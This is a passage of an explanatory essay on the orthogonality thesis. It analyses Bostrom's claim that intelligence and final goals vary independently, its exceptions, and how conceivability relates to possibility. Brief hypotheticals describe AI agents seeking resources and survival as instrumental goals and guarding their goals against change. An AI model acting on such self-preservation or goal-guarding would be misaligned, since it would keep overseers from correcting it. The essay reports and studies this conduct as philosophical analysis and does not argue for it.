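# The orthogonality thesis: its logical, physical, practical, strong and statistical versions

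## What the orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and final goals can be combined in more or less any way, so a highly intelligent machine need not have good or even sensible aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous. These arguments hold that if intelligence does not ensure good goals, whoever builds a very capable machine has to address its goals separately. The thesis is much disputed, partly because people interpret it as claims of very different strength.

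Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In geometry, orthogonal lines are at right angles. Bostrom also put the thesis as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". On this view, an agent's intelligence does not fix what it wants, just as a ship's latitude does not fix its longitude. Bostrom restated the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a sentence that Jessica Taylor quotes in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). He kept the phrase about combining intelligence with goals but left out the one about agents freely varying.

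He was arguing against the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good, or would at least come to share the benevolence and curiosity that people associate with wisdom. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong calls the argument that intelligent beings would necessarily behave morally "surprisingly common" and cites published versions of it. His earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, opens with the informal version of the argument, that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality" on its own.

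### Intelligence

The standard example is an agent that wants only paperclips, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give such an agent a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. The number rises with the total number of paperclips in the universe and depends on nothing else.

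To act on that goal, the agent has to answer two questions, which Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out in the Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis*: how many paperclips would result from following a given policy π, and how can the agent find a policy that would result in many? If N is the number of paperclips, the agent estimates the expected value E[N | π] for various policies and looks for a π that makes it large. Only N depends on the goal. The rest is forecasting and search, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence: "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". If N were the number of happy people instead, the two questions would have the same form, though the answers might be much harder to find.

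Armstrong points out that some agents, such as neural networks and human beings, are not built around a utility function. He therefore uses a looser test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making paperclips whether it starts in a steelworks, in a bank or alone in a desert, then making paperclips is one of its goals.

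An agent can be intelligent in this sense whether or not its ends are worth pursuing. Bostrom's example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his point requires only that the man could be an excellent planner. For the same reason, he states the thesis in terms of intelligence and avoids "rationality", which some philosophers define to include standards for ends. Armstrong finds that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" as better terms, but keeps the established word.

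Defining "intelligent" to exclude anything devoted to paperclips would make the thesis false by definition. Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that the new definition would not change what a powerful paperclip-making machine could do, and he seems right.

High intelligence brings knowledge of morality, at least in the sense that the paperclip agent could predict very accurately what people will call right and wrong. Whether such knowledge must also motivate the agent is an old question. Bostrom compares his thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom says he does not rely on it.

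Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, distinguishes two possible meanings of "the AI can grasp a moral proposition". It might mean that the AI can consider whether the proposition is true, or that it can also conclude that it is. A superintelligent machine, one that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field, could certainly consider the question. Whether it could conclude that the proposition is true depends on whether the proposition is true in a sense that does not vary with the agent's own goal, so Häggström leaves a question about the nature of morality open here.

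### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The paperclip agent may earn money, study metallurgy and guard its power supply, but these goals are all instrumental, and it would drop any of them if it found a better way to make paperclips. The manager of a paperclip factory may think about paperclips all day and still have no final goal involving them, if she does the job for the salary.

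The thesis is only about final goals. Bostrom defends something close to the opposite for instrumental goals. His instrumental convergence thesis says that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival, because those help with almost any goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws the same contrast. A finding that all clever agents try to acquire resources would therefore be no evidence against orthogonality.

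The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip agent could not see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier aim, and switch. Häggström answered by appealing to the definition of a final goal. An agent that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal, he said, but something like "make paperclips until a worthier aim turns up". This is a fair point about what the term means, but it gives no reason to think that a highly intelligent agent could have the unconditional goal. Lindenfors was really asking about that possibility, which needs a separate argument.

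### The graph and the formula

Bostrom asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point pairs a level of intelligence with a final goal. The paperclip agents all lie on one line, from one barely able to bend wire to a superintelligence that runs an industry. According to the thesis, nearly every point on the graph corresponds to a possible agent. According to the opposing view, convergence, all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with one of a small set of final goals, so the high-intelligence region of the graph would be empty apart from a few lines.

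The thesis also allows for intelligent agents devoted to human welfare. Yudkowsky gives equal weight to two conclusions he draws from it, that people could build a "nice" AI and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not become nice by itself. The thesis doesn't rank goals, so someone can accept that an agent devoted to making paperclips is possible without believing that paperclips are as valuable as people.

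The points stand for possible agents, most of which will never exist. Bostrom thinks of human minds as a small cluster among all possible minds, in which even the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours, so we would learn little about the rest of the graph by surveying clever people. One possible agent, of any design, is enough to fill a point. Some designs do restrict goals. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose formulation only allows it to care about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily adapt it to care about making large diamonds in the world. This isn't a counterexample to the thesis, because an agent with a different design might be able to have that goal.

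Armstrong takes the thesis to be about possible states, although the words "freely vary" can suggest that a single agent must be able to become more intelligent while keeping the same goal. On his reading, a clever paperclip agent has to be possible, but it need not have developed from a less intelligent one.

The picture of intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph has faults. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that goals have no natural order and asks what the second axis would represent. For example, making paperclips doesn't rank above or below counting grains of sand. Goals can be ranked by a chosen measure, such as how well they agree with human welfare, but the graph then shows only how intelligence relates to that measure. The intelligence axis is also a simplification. Häggström notes that intelligence has many dimensions, and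 he counts an agent as more intelligent only if it gains on at least one of them and loses on none. By that rule, it may be impossible to rank a better forecaster against a better planner.

A formula avoids both problems, because it needs only a set of intelligence levels (or profiles of abilities) and a set of goals, in no particular order:

**For every level k and every goal g: ◇∃x (Int(x) = k and Goal(x) = g)**

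The diamond ◇ stands for "it is possible that" and ∃x for "there is an agent x such that". If k is the ability of the best human engineer and g is the goal of making paperclips, the formula implies that there could be an agent that wants only to make paperclips and is as able as that engineer. Because the diamond comes after "for every", each pairing of ability and goal must be possible, but the pairings need not all exist in the same world.

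A single impossible pair of intelligence level and goal would make the formula false as it stands. Showing that one such pair exists is much easier than establishing convergence. Armstrong's draft distinguishes the two, using "incompleteness" for the claim that there are some goals no superintelligence people could design would be able to have. He also narrows the thesis to the half that people dispute, which is that high intelligence can go with any given goal. The other half then follows, because one can always make an agent less capable, leaving aside goals too complex for a simple mind to hold.

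### What the formula leaves open

Taylor finds the main ambiguity of Bostrom's sentence in the words "could in principle", which correspond to the diamond, the symbol for possibility. A clever paperclip agent is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is metaphysically possible if it could have existed given the natures of the things involved, even under other laws of physics. It is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it, and practically possible if people could build it with methods and resources they have or could realistically get. Bostrom refers to logical possibility in a footnote. Armstrong argues both about agents that can exist in theory and about agents that people could build.

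The word "every" is stronger than Bostrom's own wording. He wrote "more or less any", twice, and he names some exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Miller and colleagues take the hedge to mean that the thesis describes what one should typically expect to be possible and is not an infallible principle. It is hard to say how large an exception the hedge allows, because there are infinitely many goals, and "nearly all" of an infinite collection has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure it.

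The formula does not specify how hard an agent is to create or how much computing power it needs. Suppose that a paperclip agent of a given ability needed a computer the size of a planet, while an equally able agent devoted to human welfare ran in one data centre. Both would be possible, so the formula would be true of both. Bostrom expects the opposite difference, that an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

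The formula also leaves out the agent's environment. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip agent among rivals that can observe at least part of what it wants and are powerful enough to threaten it or refuse to deal with it. The agent might get more paperclips by rewriting its own goal so that the rivals would trust it. One can therefore require each pair to be possible in every environment, or only in at least one.

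The formula also doesn't concern frequency. Co-possibility, the claim that every pairing is possible, differs from statistical independence, the claim that in a stated population, knowing an agent's intelligence gives no information about its goals. Imagine a million highly intelligent machines, all but one of which want human welfare, alongside a crowd of dim machines that want all sorts of things. If the exception wants paperclips, then a highly intelligent agent can have that goal, but learning that a machine in this population is highly intelligent would still reveal a great deal about its goals. The usual vocabulary blurs the difference. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* warns that many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and Bostrom refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* says more carefully that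 training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

### "Strong" and "weak"

Many authors label their versions "strong" and "weak", but they mean different things by these labels. On Arbital, the weak form is that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal (one for which feasible computation can find good plans), some possible agent design pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need involve no difficulty beyond working out how to make paperclips. The article also mentions an "ultraweak" version, the most that a sceptic would grant because there are so many possible minds. Taylor adopts Arbital's weak and strong forms.

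Miller and colleagues use the same two words for the question of environments, with "strong" meaning any environment and "weak" meaning at least one. Armstrong's "strong" thesis is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal. His more cautious claim is that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "strong orthogonality" for a claim about which goals last through training, self-modification and competition. The post rejects that claim but grants that a brilliant paperclip agent exists somewhere in the space of possible minds, so it accepts much of what Armstrong calls strong.

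From here on, "the strong thesis" means Arbital's strong form, and "the orthogonality thesis" without an adjective means Bostrom's claim. The versions about environments, competition or frequency are described by what they assert.

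## "More or less any": the exceptions to the thesis

The phrase "more or less any" allows for exceptions, and just before stating the thesis Bostrom mentions "some weak constraints" on which points of his graph represent possible agents. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motives. An agent may also need some processing power before its motives can connect with its decisions. An agent with an urgent wish to be stupid is an exception only if it can modify itself.

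Bostrom rewrote the passage for his 2014 book, dropping the word "weak" and writing only that "some qualifications could be added". He also merged the points about memory and decisions. The blogger Lincoln Cannon compared the two wordings in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) and thought the new one better, but still not right. He argued that limited memory rules out innumerable goals, and that logic and physics rule out innumerable others because an agent that pursued them would undermine itself. In his view, so many qualifications defeat Bostrom's basic point. Whether they do depends on which goals each exception rules out.

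### Goals too large for the agent

Descriptions of up to n bits can pick out at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 different goals, while infinitely many goals need longer descriptions. Cannon is therefore right that nearly all the goals someone could in principle describe have descriptions too long to fit in an agent's finite memory. This is true of a superintelligence as well as a thermostat, because more memory raises the limit without removing it.

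The loss matters less than you might expect from the numbers. A megabyte holds as much text as a long novel, enough to describe making paperclips, serving human welfare and probably any other goal a person has written down. The goals that don't fit include patternless rankings of every possible arrangement of the sand on a beach. Armstrong imagines a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, and another that takes the agent twenty years to consult each time. No agent could act intelligently on either, so he excludes goals whose complexity would cripple the agent.

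An agent might avoid the limit by storing a pointer to its goal. In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope. He thinks this could still make the agent somewhat less efficient, because even the pointer may take up more room than the simplest goals.

Such an agent may not have the goal described in the envelope. Bostrom's point about decisions suggests that a machine that stores an essay on human welfare but never consults it when choosing what to do doesn't want human welfare. If the agent opens the envelope and acts on what it reads, the goal affects its decisions, so it seems fair to count the goal as the agent's own.

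An agent has to understand some goals, as well as store them, in order to have them. In the comments on *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor remarks that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. A reader replies that understanding a goal is different from being able to work out how to achieve it. Only failing to understand a goal would be an exception to the thesis, because people often want things they have no idea how to get.

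Apart from excluding goals too large for any agent, these limits rule out only combinations of simple minds and complex goals. They therefore don't support convergence, which is a claim about highly intelligent agents.

### Goals about the agent's own intelligence

Armstrong is blunter than Bostrom and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His first example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some true statement unprovable from them. He constructed one such statement, which amounts to the claim that those axioms cannot prove it. An agent that proves things only from a fixed set of such axioms has its own Gödel statement.

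Armstrong gives the example in a single line, so the details here are a reconstruction. Suppose the agent at level 1 reasons from axioms F₁, its more intelligent self at level 2 reasons from axioms F₂, which prove everything F₁ proves and more, and so on. Let G₂ be the Gödel statement of F₂. At level 1 the agent wants to prove G₂ but can't, because F₂ doesn't prove G₂ and F₁ proves nothing that F₂ doesn't. If it rises to level 2, it still can't. At level 3 it may be able to, since F₃ might include the assumption that F₂ is consistent, from which G₂ follows. But its more intelligent self is now at level 4, so it wants to prove G₄ instead.

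An agent at any level could spend its life pursuing this goal, though it could never achieve it. It can't keep the same target when its level changes, because only an agent at level 1 can want to prove G₂ as the Gödel statement of its own next self. On this reading, Armstrong is right to describe such motives as "mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence". Whether the example also shows that a level of intelligence and a goal can be impossible to combine depends on how one counts goals. If a goal is defined by its wording, agents at every level can have this one, but if it is defined by the particular statement to be proved, each version of the goal belongs to only one level.

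His other examples are simpler. One agent wants to be much less efficient, and another wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. Armstrong grants that such an agent might start at any level of intelligence, but he thinks it wouldn't stay there, and he finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent. He therefore excludes every goal that refers intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

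Armstrong excludes more goals than he needs to. He takes the thesis to be about which agents can exist, and a brilliant agent that wants to be stupid exists for as long as it stays brilliant. It need not have made itself brilliant, because someone could have built it that way. If it cannot alter itself, it may stay brilliant for years against its wishes, which is presumably why Bostrom limits his exception to minds that can modify themselves. Armstrong's rule would also exclude the wish to become as intelligent as possible, which hardly conflicts with being intelligent.

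On Arbital, Yudkowsky also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. He intends his version of the thesis to cover goals that concern only results.

None of these exceptions depends on whether a goal is good. Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, assume that "more or less" covers paradoxes, such as goals that imply reducing one's own intelligence, but not ethical limits. If the phrase could cover ethical limits, someone who believed that no superintelligence could be cruel might still accept the thesis. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, raises self-referential contradictions as one of four criticisms of Bostrom's two theses, about final and instrumental goals. He judges the criticisms "far from conclusive".

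### Armstrong's narrower theses

With these exclusions, Armstrong's restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He keeps the words "more or less" even though he has already named his exceptions, and he doesn't explain what else they are for.

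He argues directly for the restricted thesis only for agents that can exist in theory. For agents that people could build, he thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it, and he falls back on his weaker claim of "extremely little constraint", with the same two provisos. He expects the weaker claim to keep nearly all of the thesis's practical implications.

Suppose people could build a superintelligence with any goal except counting grains of sand. The weaker claim would still be true. The restricted thesis would be false if it covered every goal, but "more or less" probably allows for this exception, so the two claims differ less than they seem to.

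*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* finds another ambiguity in the weaker claim. It takes Armstrong to mean that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but says the more natural reading is that high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any motivation. The first reading fits Armstrong's arguments better, since most of them are about what can exist or what people could build.

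Lincoln Cannon suggests a looser version, that final goals could vary much more among possible intelligences than people would guess from dealing with animals and other humans. Hardly anyone in this debate would deny that, but it doesn't help identify which goals a superintelligence could have.

### Goals that nobody can achieve

Armstrong allows for impossible goals. He writes that an agent could have the goal of disproving modus ponens within classical logic. Modus ponens is the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "if P then Q". The agent would quickly realise that achieving its goal means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

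Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. He points out that nobody could do this, even if aliens offered to pay for it. His strong thesis allows for any difficulty in the goal itself. He and Armstrong do not conflict, because he is discussing which goals an agent can pursue successfully, while Armstrong is discussing which goals an agent can have.

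Impossible goals become a problem when an agent is certain they are impossible. Let the utility function U be 1 if the number of apples is both even and odd, and 0 otherwise. An agent certain that no number can be both will find that E[U | π] = 0 for every policy π, so it has no reason to choose one policy over another. An agent that wants to draw a round square but is certain it never can is in the same position, and nothing either agent does because of its goal could distinguish them. But an agent with such a goal that gives classical logic even a one-in-a-million chance of being inconsistent has a reason to look for the inconsistency.

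An impossible goal can therefore guide an agent only while it has some doubt that the goal is impossible. This is awkward for Armstrong, because a superintelligence is the agent most likely to lose that doubt. Once it does, the goal no longer affects its decisions, and by Bostrom's test it may no longer have the goal. One could reply that it would still act on the goal if it came to think success was possible. Either way, excluding self-contradictory goals would weaken the thesis very little.

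Other goals fail because they are about things that don't exist. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on the Arbital article, asks about an agent that wants to maximise phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. He also wonders whether a paperclip agent would loosen its definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can attract paper. Yudkowsky replied that paperclips and phlogiston are not different cases, and referred him to a discussion of an AI that can only consider theories in which the world is made of classical atoms. Presumably, he meant that real paperclips aren't made of classical atoms either, so both agents would have to work out what their goals mean in a world that differs from the one they assumed.

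### Keeping a goal while intelligence changes

Armstrong sets aside the dynamic reading of "freely vary", on which one agent keeps its goal as its intelligence changes, partly because it is hard to define. One version of it is:

**For every goal g and any two levels j and k: ◇∃x (x has g at level j, and later has g at level k)**

This implies the static claim, that some possible agent has the goal at level k, but the static claim doesn't imply it.

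Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its own final goals. It might have a final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It might delete part of its utility function because that part takes up too much storage for how rarely it would make a difference. Or it might change its goals because other agents have preferences about them. Miller and colleagues argue that strong competition could push many agents towards nearly the same goal.

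An agent can also give up its intelligence. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An artificial agent with reliable expert advice might likewise decide that its own intelligence wasn't worth maintaining. Its final goal need not involve intelligence, so Armstrong's exclusion would not cover this case. But an agent with the same goal and no adviser might have good reason to stay intelligent, and the formula requires only that one such agent be possible. These cases are exceptions to a more demanding claim, that agents generally keep their goals and abilities as they develop.

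Taylor raises a different problem for agents that become more intelligent. As an agent learns, it may come to describe the world in new concepts, and it then has to translate the goals it formed in the old ones. She compares this to having a house plan that shows too few rooms, connected in the wrong way, which can't be matched to the correct plan without some distortion. Taylor thinks human values would be distorted in this way on the path to superintelligence. An agent built with the right concepts from the start would avoid the problem, so the argument applies only to the dynamic claim, not the static one.

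To argue that goals last, Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse because he doesn't want the murders that would follow, and a paperclip agent would refuse to become benevolent for a similar reason. Geraschenko replies that the example shows self-modifying agents will try to preserve their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. He thinks circular preferences illustrate the difference.

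### Circular preferences and the charge of tautology

An agent has circular preferences if, for example, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it holds B. It will pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It then holds B again, has lost three pennies, and will make the same trades again. No utility function over A, B and C fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. If the agent protects its preferences from change, as Gandhi does, it will also remain exploitable.

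It is less clear that circular preferences rule out great intelligence. Bostrom considers a similar agent, whose beliefs break the rules of probability, so that a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little from having such beliefs. The same might be true of an agent with circular preferences if nobody offered it trades that exploited those preferences.

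The defenders of orthogonality whom Geraschenko had spoken to excluded circular preferences from the space of goals. He doesn't object, but he asks what else will have to be excluded. He suggests that an agent that understands symmetry may well be unable to have some other goals. He argues that if "goals" means all those that our current understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude, the thesis is probably false, because better understanding is likely to exclude more. If it means whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology. He suspects that people use one meaning to defend the thesis and the other to draw conclusions from it, without noticing the switch.

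Geraschenko also rejects the argument that there are so many possible minds that one of them must have any given goal. There are infinitely many integers, yet it is a theorem that none has two different prime factorisations. He thinks there is probably a theorem by which enough cognitive power implies some restriction on goals.

Yudkowsky agreed that the argument from the number of minds would prove too much on its own, since it supports circular preferences just as well. He valued it as a corrective for people who begin by asking what AIs will want, as though AIs were a single new species. He thought his later arguments, such as the one about Gandhi, did not support circular preferences. He also couldn't see why the issue mattered. Every argument he knew of that relies on orthogonality still works if one considers only agents without circular preferences, because these should still include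 both a paperclip agent and a friendly agent.

This last reply is good but limited. Both of those goals rank outcomes without circularity, so excluding circular preferences removes neither. The reply does not rule out an undiscovered theorem that would exclude one of them, and Geraschenko had said that circular preferences were only an illustration of that possibility. But he doesn't name a goal that such a theorem would exclude, and the possibility of such a theorem is only a reason to be less confident in the thesis.

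Whether the charge of tautology holds depends on how one states the exclusions. An exclusion is circular if we can't tell whether it covers a goal without first knowing whether an intelligent agent could have that goal. The exclusion of cyclic preferences isn't circular, because we can check a ranking for loops without knowing anything about intelligence. Armstrong's exclusion of complex goals is somewhat circular, because it removes goals whose complexity would cripple the agent, but a fixed limit on the goal's size, such as a megabyte, would remove the circularity.

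His exclusion of goals that refer to the agent's intelligence is harder to apply. "Do what Alice wants" doesn't mention intelligence, but if Alice wants the agent to be stupid, it has the same result as wanting to be stupid. Excluding every goal that would make its owner less intelligent would come close to assuming that intelligent agents stay intelligent. If the claim is static, it doesn't need this broader exclusion, because a brilliant, obedient agent can exist at the moment Alice makes her request.

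The exclusions also depend on what a goal ranks. Armstrong remarks in his earlier draft that any agent making a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function. This is true even of the agent that keeps paying to swap A, B and C, because a utility function can assign 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those trades and 0 to every other history. Excluding circular preferences therefore rules something out only if goals rank results in the world and not the agent's own series of choices. Yudkowsky's limit to goals about results also ensures this.

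With these repairs, the thesis is that for any consistent ranking of results that fits in a megabyte and doesn't concern the agent's own mind, there could be a highly intelligent agent with that ranking as its final goal. This version is neither circular nor a tautology. Making paperclips meets these conditions, so the thesis would be false if every sufficiently intelligent agent had to give up paperclips for human welfare. On Arbital, Yudkowsky similarly writes that the thesis would be in trouble if agents found it especially hard to go on pursuing any goal except kindness.

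A theorem of the kind Geraschenko expects could refute this version too, if it excluded a goal that passes the tests. Defenders of this version would then have to abandon it or admit that they had narrowed it. Bostrom's "more or less" makes it too easy to avoid both, because one can always add the excluded goal to the exceptions.

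## Conceivable, logically possible and metaphysically possible agents

Even with the exceptions set aside, the thesis depends on what "there could be" means. The claim that a brilliant paperclip agent involves no contradiction is much easier to defend than the claim that one could really have existed. Both claims differ from the observation that people can imagine such an agent, which is where Bostrom's argument begins.

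### Three kinds of possibility

Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and nomologically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) calls nomological possibility physical possibility. Philosophers disagree more about metaphysical possibility. Many define it as truth in at least one possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been, but this leaves open which ways things could have been. The philosopher Kit Fine's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), is more informative. On his view, a truth is metaphysically necessary if it holds because of the natures of things, so whatever those natures allow is metaphysically possible.

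Philosophers usually hold that everything physically possible is metaphysically possible, and that everything metaphysically possible is logically possible, but that neither converse is true. A spaceship that travels faster than light would break a law of nature, but most philosophers think the laws could have been different, so they count it as metaphysically possible. Water without hydrogen is the usual example of something logically possible but metaphysically impossible.

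The water example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that people discover some necessary truths by experience. His argument has two premises:

1. If water is H₂O, then water is necessarily H₂O.
2. Water is H₂O.

It follows that water is necessarily H₂O. Chemists established the second premise. Kripke defended the first by reflecting on how people use the word "water". He took it to pick out the same substance whichever possible world they are describing. If the lakes of another world hold a different clear, drinkable liquid, that liquid isn't water. Someone in 1700 could have imagined water without hydrogen and found no contradiction, because no one can work out what water is made of by reasoning alone.

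Physical, metaphysical and logical possibility are nested, which determines what each kind of evidence can establish about the orthogonality thesis. If the laws of nature allow a superintelligent paperclip agent, then one is also metaphysically and logically possible. If its description contains a contradiction, it is impossible in all three senses, but a consistent description leaves open whether it is metaphysically or physically possible.

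Some philosophers reject the nested picture. David Chalmers holds that logical and metaphysical possibility coincide, once we distinguish two ways of reading sentences like "water is not H₂O". On his view, a fully coherent description of a paperclip agent would show that the agent is metaphysically possible. Sydney Shoemaker holds that metaphysical and physical possibility coincide. If so, showing that the agent is metaphysically possible would require showing that it is physically possible.

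Conceivability, by contrast, concerns what someone can think. In a weak sense, you can conceive of something if you can't rule it out by reasoning. In a stronger sense, you must be able to imagine a situation in which it is true. Before doing a long multiplication, for example, you can't rule out that the answer ends in 7, but you aren't imagining a situation in which it does.

### Which claim Bostrom makes

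Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate the decimal places of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. When he introduces his graph, he says that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal, and that each point on the graph represents "a logically possible artificial agent", apart from the weak constraints.

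Bostrom limits the claim further in a footnote. He says the thesis implies that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal "is logically possible", but not that anyone could easily give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even if they already knew how to make it intelligent. So a critic can't refute the thesis by showing that some goal is hard to install.

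The thesis is also not a claim about which agents are likely to exist. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives the example of a species that works towards its own extinction. Such a species is possible, but natural selection would be unlikely to produce it.

Bostrom probably doesn't mean logical possibility in the strict sense. His first exception is a very unintelligent system with very complex motives. Such a system would have too little memory for those motives, but that is a fact about how such systems work, not a formal contradiction. Strict logical possibility is also too weak a claim to need defending in a paper, since even a superintelligent teapot is logically possible in that sense. Philosophers often use "logically possible" loosely for whatever could have been the case, and Bostrom probably does too, which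 would bring his claim close to one about metaphysical possibility.

Other defenders describe the thesis differently. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls it a statement about computer science, concerning the "logical design space" of possible agents. Armstrong goes beyond Bostrom's footnote by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals "can exist in our universe".

### From conceivable to possible

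People can easily seem to conceive of something impossible. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler put forward a conjecture which implies that no fifth power is the sum of just four other fifth powers of positive whole numbers. For almost two centuries, a mathematician could picture a colleague at a blackboard writing the last line of a proof. Then in 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin searched by computer and found this:

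**27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵**

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so the conjecture is false and has no valid proof. The scene at the blackboard was possible, since a lecturer can convince a room of something false. But the mathematician had pictured only people accepting a proof, not the steps of the proof.

The usual picture of a paperclip superintelligence has a similar gap, because it includes a machine turning a planet into paperclips but not how the machine thinks. People could imagine the same scene even if planning at that level required concern for other beings.

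Chalmers infers possibility from conceivability only when one can imagine a situation in which the claim is true and fill in any missing detail, and when no amount of better reasoning would reveal a contradiction. He calls this ideal conceivability. Euler's conjecture fails this test as soon as someone tries to fill in the proof. Nobody can reason ideally about a superintelligence, so one can say only that critics have looked for a contradiction in the paperclip agent and have not found one. Chalmers regards surviving such scrutiny as very good evidence of possibility.

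Stephen Yablo sets a weaker standard for conceivability and draws a weaker conclusion from it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, a claim is conceivable for a person if she can imagine a world that she takes to make it true. Conceiving of it gives her evidence that it is possible, but later discoveries can overturn that evidence.

Peter van Inwagen is more sceptical. He compares judging what is possible to judging objects by sight, which we do reliably at close range and badly at a distance. We can tell that the couch could have been on the other side of the room, but he thinks we should suspend judgement about far-fetched cases, which surely include a superintelligence devoted to paperclips. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* takes his key argument to be that we can't describe such scenarios in the relevant detail. It defends a version of Yablo's test and warns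 that the same argument would threaten everyday judgements, presumably because nobody describes the couch scenario in full detail either. This is a fair objection to van Inwagen's standard, but it doesn't show that the paperclip agent would meet a more reasonable one.

A better answer to van Inwagen is to supply some of the detail, as Yudkowsky did in a 2013 passage quoted in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*. He wrote that if something can answer the factual question of how many paperclips each action would lead to, one can make a paperclip-seeking agent by "hooking up that answer to motor output".

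Most people would find a superintelligence devoted to human welfare less strange than one devoted to making paperclips. Yet the benevolent one could work out how to make an enormous number of paperclips, and it would have a reason to do so if a kidnapper demanded them as ransom. Suppose a second machine has the same powers of forecasting and search, plus a part that carries out whichever plan would produce the most paperclips. It would be a paperclip agent about as capable as the benevolent one. Anyone who thinks that only the benevolent machine is possible has to explain why the second is not. They can hardly say that a superintelligence would be unable to work out how to make the paperclips, because that would be a failure of intelligence. They would have to find the fault in the step from working out the plan to carrying it out.

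On Arbital, Yudkowsky himself points out a difficulty with this connection. No agent has time to think about everything, so it has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to use computing power on. It must rank these options to choose between them, so forecasting is not completely separate from goals. A critic might say that a paperclip agent would lack curiosity, ignore electromagnetism and fall behind in science. Yudkowsky replies that the critic is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. If studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip agent would see this and study it.

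This argument is much stronger than picturing a machine covering a planet with paperclips. It is closer to an outline of a proof, because a critic can examine each step, although some steps are still rough. It also depends on some superintelligence being possible. Mathematical designs such as AIXI make some of the steps precise but need unlimited computing power.

### What a hidden necessity would look like

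For the thesis to be false of paperclips, there would have to be some level of intelligence k at which the following holds:

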